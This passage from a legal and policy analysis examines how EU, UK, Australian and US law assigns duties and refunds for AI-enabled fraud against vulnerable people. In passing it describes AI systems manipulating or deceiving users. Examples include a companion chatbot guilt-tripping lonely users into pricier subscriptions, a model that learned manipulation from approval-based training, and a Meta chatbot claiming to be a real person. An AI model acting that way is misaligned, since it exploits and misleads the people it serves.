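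Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", a phrase that Anthropic's usage policy repeats. Dementia counts as a disability, and poverty or heavy debt as an economic situation. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines advise authorities to read the Act's bans narrowly because they carry its highest fines. The guidelines exclude loneliness from the social and economic category, since anyone can be lonely, but accept that the separate ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) may cover it. Grief probably falls outside the category for the same reason. Article 5(1)(b) may therefore not apply to a fraudster who targets a 50-year-old because her husband has just died.

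The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can break it without meaning to. Significant harm includes financial harm, and the Act's preamble also mentions harm that builds up over time. That would help chronic victims of mail fraud, who lost a little money at a time.

National authorities can fine a company that violates Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. No published decision appears to have applied this provision yet, so it is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret it.

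A fraudster might ask a general assistant to rank 300 pensioners by signs of dementia and write each of them a letter from an invented pension office. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, but someone who lives off fraud could hardly claim that exemption. His use seems to meet every part of the ban. The ban adds little, however, because he could already go to prison for fraud, and a regulator is unlikely to deter someone who is already hiding from the police.

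The developer's position is less clear. The Commission holds developers and users responsible "each within their respective responsibilities", and a general assistant exploits people only if somebody asks it to. A developer would have a good defence if it had trained its model to refuse such requests and monitored accounts, but a much weaker one if it knew about the fraud and did nothing.

If the fraudster asks only for the ranking and writes the letters himself, the AI system has not influenced any pensioner's behaviour. The ban may therefore not cover the profiling, even though stopping the profiling would protect all 300 people before he contacted them.

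A companion app's chatbot might tell lonely users that it will miss them unless they buy a more expensive subscription. Loneliness alone would not bring this under the ban in Article 5(1)(b). The ban could cover users who are also confused or in debt, if the app exploits their confusion or debt. The harm might also be too small for the ban to apply. An extra €10 a month is unlikely to be significant for most people, but €400 a month could be ruinous for someone on a small pension.

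The ban on manipulation fits this case better because it doesn't depend on why the user is vulnerable. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to significant harm, even if the company doesn't intend any harm. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data or individual vulnerabilities to write highly persuasive messages.

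The manipulation ban also covers a system that has learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example from training data containing many instances of manipulation. A company could therefore break the law by releasing the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval, if the model caused serious harm. If a model targeted users who liked red, the manipulation ban might apply, but Article 5(1)(b) probably would not, because liking red is not an age, a disability or a social situation.

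### Duties to prevent fraud

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 treats certain fraud offences as priorities. According to a minister's answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026), regulated services must stop users from encountering fraudulent content, remove it quickly and reduce the risk that fraudsters use the service. These duties cover what users post, such as a fake profile on a social network.

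Separate duties on paid advertising are not yet in force. The regulator, Ofcom, published draft codes for the largest social media and search services in July 2026 and consulted on them until 2 October (Ofcom, *Consultation*, 2026). PPC Land reports that Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the nearly 40 proposed measures would make platforms verify advertisers, stress-test their AI tools and put senior managers in charge of preventing fraud.

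If a platform tested its AI tool on known scams, it would find out whether the tool rewrites them to appeal to people in money trouble, as Meta's did for a reporter. Such testing could be very useful, but the proposals cover only paid advertisements, so they would not help if the fraudster messaged the same people privately.

**European Union.** In November 2025 negotiators agreed on a Payment Services Regulation, which mainly binds banks and other payment firms. These firms will have to check that a payee's name matches the account, let customers set spending limits, and share fraud information with one another. A payment firm without suitable safeguards will be liable for its customers' losses. In some cases the regulation also applies to online platforms and communications companies, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

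The regulation does not apply yet. A parliamentary committee voted on the agreed text on 5 May 2026, and Ecovis (*RegRally Insights*, 2026) expects the rules to apply about 21 months after official publication, which would be early 2028 at the earliest.

**Australia.** The Scams Prevention Framework is the broadest of the three, because it puts banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms under one law. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and the government designated the first sectors on 28 May 2026. ASIC, the country's financial regulator, says in *Scams Prevention Framework* that most duties start on 31 March 2027. Companies will then have to take stronger action to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million for each breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages.

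The government's proposal of November 2025 covered social media, search engines and instant messaging, but the anti-scam association GASA notes in *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* that it left out dating apps and online marketplaces. Leaving out dating apps is a serious gap in protection against romance fraud, because a dating service may be the only company that can see whom a fraudster approaches.

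Preparations are also running late. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, found that the Treasury had identified 15 major and 16 minor delays by March 2026. The framework may start on time but without all the detailed codes that companies need to comply with it.

**AI developers.** None of these three regimes requires a company to prevent fraud just because it develops an AI model. Google and Meta come under some of them because they run search engines or social networks. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, can cover a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share content, but generally not one that only answers a single user. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even then, those duties would not clearly cover targeting requests, because a list of lonely homeowners is not in itself illegal content, as a fake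 investment page is.

A developer is more likely to come under financial regulation if its agent handles money. In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance for companies whose AI agents may be offering regulated financial services (PYMNTS, *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity*, 2026). The FCA also plans a framework covering an agent's identity, its authority to act for the user and who is accountable for its actions (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Such rules could settle who pays when an agent sends a widow's savings to a fraudster on her instructions, but they would not address an assistant that helped the fraudster find her.

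### Refunds in the United Kingdom

Authorised push payment (APP) fraud means deceiving someone into sending a payment themselves. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most individuals, very small businesses and charities that lose money this way through domestic bank transfers. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days and recovers half from the firm that received the money. Before then, receiving firms rarely paid anything, although they held the fraudsters' accounts.

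A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly careless, and it can deduct up to £100 from each claim. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable and this materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules define a vulnerable consumer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm". This definition is much wider than the list in the EU's AI Act and can cover people who are grieving or lonely. The table shows how the rules would apply to several losses.

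| What happened | Refund the rules require |
|---|---|
| A customer who took reasonable care lost £20,000 | £19,900 to £20,000 |
| A customer ignored clear warnings and was grossly careless, losing £20,000 | None |
| A customer did the same because of early dementia | £20,000 |
| A customer lost £120,000 | Up to £85,000 |
| A customer sent £20,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange for a fake investment | None |
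| A customer sent £20,000 straight to a foreign account | None |

Excluding cryptocurrency probably leaves out many victims of romance baiting. The £85,000 limit affects few people. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that more than 99% of eligible claims were below it. But the people whose claims exceed the limit have lost the most. The regulator had first planned a limit of £415,000. It lowered the figure after some banks objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

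Banks assess vulnerability after the fraud, so they can apply the exception without a stored list of vulnerable customers. But they seem to differ widely in how they apply it. Frontier found that the share of claims in which firms identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38%. Differences between the banks' customers are probably not large enough to explain that range. A bank can also save money by overlooking vulnerability, because it may then reject the claim or deduct £100.

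Victims must also report the fraud within 13 months. Frontier cites data from Refundee, a company that represents victims, suggesting that investment fraud can take up to 18 months on average to come to light. Refundee's clients may be unusual, but the limit will tend to exclude the people deceived for longest. The regulator is reviewing it.

### What refunds have achieved

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that, in the scheme's first 18 months, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Frontier's figure is lower, at 65% (up from 54% before the rules), because it counts nearly all APP fraud, including losses outside the scheme.

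The rules also seem to have prevented some fraud. Frontier collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of domestic transfers, and counted each fraud on the date it happened. In the year after the rules began, the monthly amount lost was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms said they had added staff, payment holds and better monitoring, partly because they now had to cover fraud losses.

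The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms to use for comparison. It relied instead on evidence that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more normal ones in the next. But chance alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than half at all five of the firms that had received the most fraud.

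Some fraudsters appear to have switched to payments the rules do not cover. Losses from international APP fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimates the scheme's net benefit, after firms' extra costs, at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rules caused all of the international increase, and also reduced frauds that victims have not yet reported, that estimate would fall to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These estimates leave out the distress victims avoid and any growth in fraud that would have happened without the rules.

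Banks' own figures look much worse. Their industry body, UK Finance, recorded 22% higher APP losses and 25% more cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, so some of these losses date from before the rules. This delay is a weaker explanation for the rise in cases, because about 69% of cases were purchase scams, such as goods that never arrive, which buyers usually notice quickly. But purchase scams made up only about a fifth of the losses. The rules may have reduced larger frauds while small ones kept growing.

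There is little sign so far that the prospect of a refund from their bank has made customers careless, although some people expected this before the scheme began. Banks have rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the share has fallen recently. But firms told Frontier that carelessness is hard to prove, and in a January 2025 survey only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme. Customers' behaviour might still change as more of them learn about it.

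### Who pays when the fraud began on a platform

In Britain, the payment firms that sent and received the money refund the victim, even if a social media company showed them the fraudulent advertisement. UK Finance traced 58% of fraud cases and 33% of losses in the first half of 2026 to online platforms. Payment firms returned £205.7 million to victims in that period. If they refunded frauds that began on platforms at the same rate as others, about £68 million of that went to people whom fraudsters first reached online.

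Banks want platforms to contribute. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that the largest platforms should face the strongest duties. Banks tend to quote platforms' share of cases, which makes platforms look responsible for most of the problem. But platforms' share of losses is about the same as that of calls and texts, which accounted for 16% of cases and 33% of losses.

The Payment Systems Regulator has no power to make Meta pay a refund, but it can publish evidence. It planned to release data in December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most, and to consult on collecting such data every year. It scheduled decisions on changes to the scheme for May 2027.

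According to the law firm Linklaters, under the new EU regulation a platform will have to repay a bank that has refunded a customer, but only if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it. If 100 people lose money to an advertisement, 60 before anyone reports it and 40 while the platform ignores the report, the platform could have to repay banks for the 40 later losses at most.

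That condition works badly for advertisements aimed at susceptible people. If a platform's software shows an advertisement for a fake investment mostly to people likely to believe it, few will report it, and the platform may stay free of liability for longer than if it had shown the advertisement to everyone.

The EU regulation will also entitle customers to a full refund if a fraudster posed as their bank's staff, provided they report the fraud to the police and the bank. This would cover people deceived by a caller claiming to be from the fraud team, but victims of the widow's online friend would instead have to show that the bank's safeguards were inadequate.

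Australia has no general rule that banks must refund victims. Customers will be able to complain about a bank, telecoms company and platform to the same ombudsman, and may get compensation from a company that did not meet its duties. Under draft rules, victims with verified losses below A$3,000 would get their money back automatically, without a full investigation. This would help most people who buy goods that never arrive, but someone who has lost her life savings would still have to show which company did not meet its duties.

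### Liability and immunity in the United States

US law punishes people who knowingly help a fraud, such as the Epsilon managers who sold lists to fraudsters. The Telemarketing Sales Rule goes a little further, forbidding anyone to substantially assist a telemarketer if they know of the deception or deliberately avoid learning of it. A company that received repeated reports about a customer and chose not to read them could therefore be liable.

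Federal law also increases the penalty for some kinds of targeting. If a telemarketing or email fraud targets people over 55, or has at least ten victims over that age, a court can add up to ten years in prison. The law is easy to apply because prosecutors don't have to show that any of these people was confused or lonely. But a fraudster who uses AI to find bankrupt 40-year-olds does not risk the extra sentence.

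These laws would rarely reach an AI developer, because its model may write thousands of scam messages without any employee knowing. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by hosting and recommending the group's content on the same terms as everyone else's. A developer would probably cite that case and argue that it offers everyone the same service. That argument would be much weaker once the developer's own monitoring had identified an account as fraudulent. In 2024 the FTC proposed making companies liable for supplying a tool when they had reason to know that a customer would use it to impersonate someone, but it does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

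Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms a further defence. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This defeats many civil claims over what users and advertisers post, but it does not block federal criminal charges.

Section 230 gives a platform weaker protection if the platform helped to create the harmful content. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest continue suing Meta over fake investment advertisements that used his image, because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to them. The same year, in *Calise v. Meta*, an appeals court let users claim that Meta had broken its promises about scam advertisements, but held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim. The lawsuits by Santa Clara County and Rhode Island may show how far courts will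 accept claims by states and counties that a platform's software directs scams to vulnerable people.

It is uncertain whether Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content provided by others, protects AI developers. A chatbot that writes a love letter for a scammer seems to be creating content, not passing on someone else's. A developer could reply that the user supplied the idea, the false name and the victim's details. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. Even if Section 230 does not apply, the victim would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty and that its failure to meet that duty caused her loss.

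American banks must generally refund electronic payments that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but this requirement doesn't normally cover payments that customers are tricked into making themselves. Rules on temporary holds let some firms delay suspicious payments but don't require them to refund payments they fail to delay. In June 2026 a House committee advanced bills that would give banks more flexibility to combat payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). Committee members disagreed about whether federal standards should replace state ones.

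**New laws and bills.** Several proposals in Congress deal with parts of the problem:

- The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in November 2025, would increase penalties for fraudsters who use AI.
- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems much as they can over other products.
- The SCAM Act, introduced in early 2026, would make platforms verify their advertisers.

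None of these proposals appears to have become law. Longer prison sentences would do little to stop scam networks in countries that don't extradite suspects. Product liability could apply to developers, but it would be better suited to cases where a companion chatbot harms its own user than to cases where a criminal misuses an assistant.

States have so far done more about companion chatbots than about fraud. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to an AI, at least where users might otherwise be misled. Such a disclosure might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, the New Jersey man who was assured by a Meta chatbot that it was a real person. Neither law stops a chatbot from pressing a lonely adult to spend money.

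### Who should bear the duty

Economists and lawyers often argue that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. Others would place the cost of fraud on whoever knew about it or whoever profited from it. The table shows how these tests apply to the companies involved.

| Test | AI developer | Advertising platform | Bank |
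|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the loss most cheaply | Sometimes, when one account profiles people in bulk | Often, for fraud that starts with an advertisement | Often, for large or unusual transfers |
| Knows about the fraud | Seldom, unless it connects separate requests | Often suspects it | Sometimes, from the payment or the receiving account |
| Profits from it | Slightly, through fees for using the model | Substantially, through advertising revenue | Slightly, through fees and deposits |

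Whoever can prevent a fraud at the lowest cost should do so. Suppose a fraudster uses a fake investment advertisement to take £2,000 from each of 50 people. The platform could find him by checking 1,000 advertisers at £20 each, for £20,000. The banks could stop the same 50 payments by questioning 50,000 customers at £1 each, for £50,000. With these invented figures, the platform should act. The answer changes if the fraudster finds his victims by telephone, or if each victim loses £40,000 in a transfer so unusual that the banks would have to question only a few customers.

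The British results give this test some support. Receiving firms could already close fraudsters' accounts, but most did much more about those accounts once they had to pay half of each refund. Platforms might respond the same way if they had to contribute to refunds, but nobody has tried this yet.

**Knowledge.** It seems fair to hold a company responsible for a fraud it knew about, but a company can avoid knowing by not looking. Under this test, a developer that keeps no records would be safer from liability than one that monitors accounts carefully. The law can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge or by requiring companies to look for fraud. Lawmakers and courts also have to decide how much suspicion counts as knowledge. Meta, for example, charged some advertisers more because it suspected them of fraud, so it could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

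Meta is estimated to earn billions of dollars a year from scam advertisements, which is a strong reason to make it give that revenue back. But this would not fully compensate the victims. If a fraudster spends £10,000 on advertising and takes £100,000, the platform's revenue covers a tenth of the loss. Developers would have even less to return, because a scam conversation costs so little to run.

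A duty to refund victims would also be harder to apply to a developer than to a bank or platform. A transfer identifies both banks, and a platform has a record of who saw an advertisement. A scam message usually doesn't reveal which model wrote it, and a ranked list of victims may never leave the fraudster's computer. If he ran an open-weight model on his own machine, the developer had no chance to stop him. It makes more sense to require developers to carry out reasonable monitoring of the services they host, and to make them pay when they keep serving an account after their own systems have given them good reason to think it is being used to defraud people.
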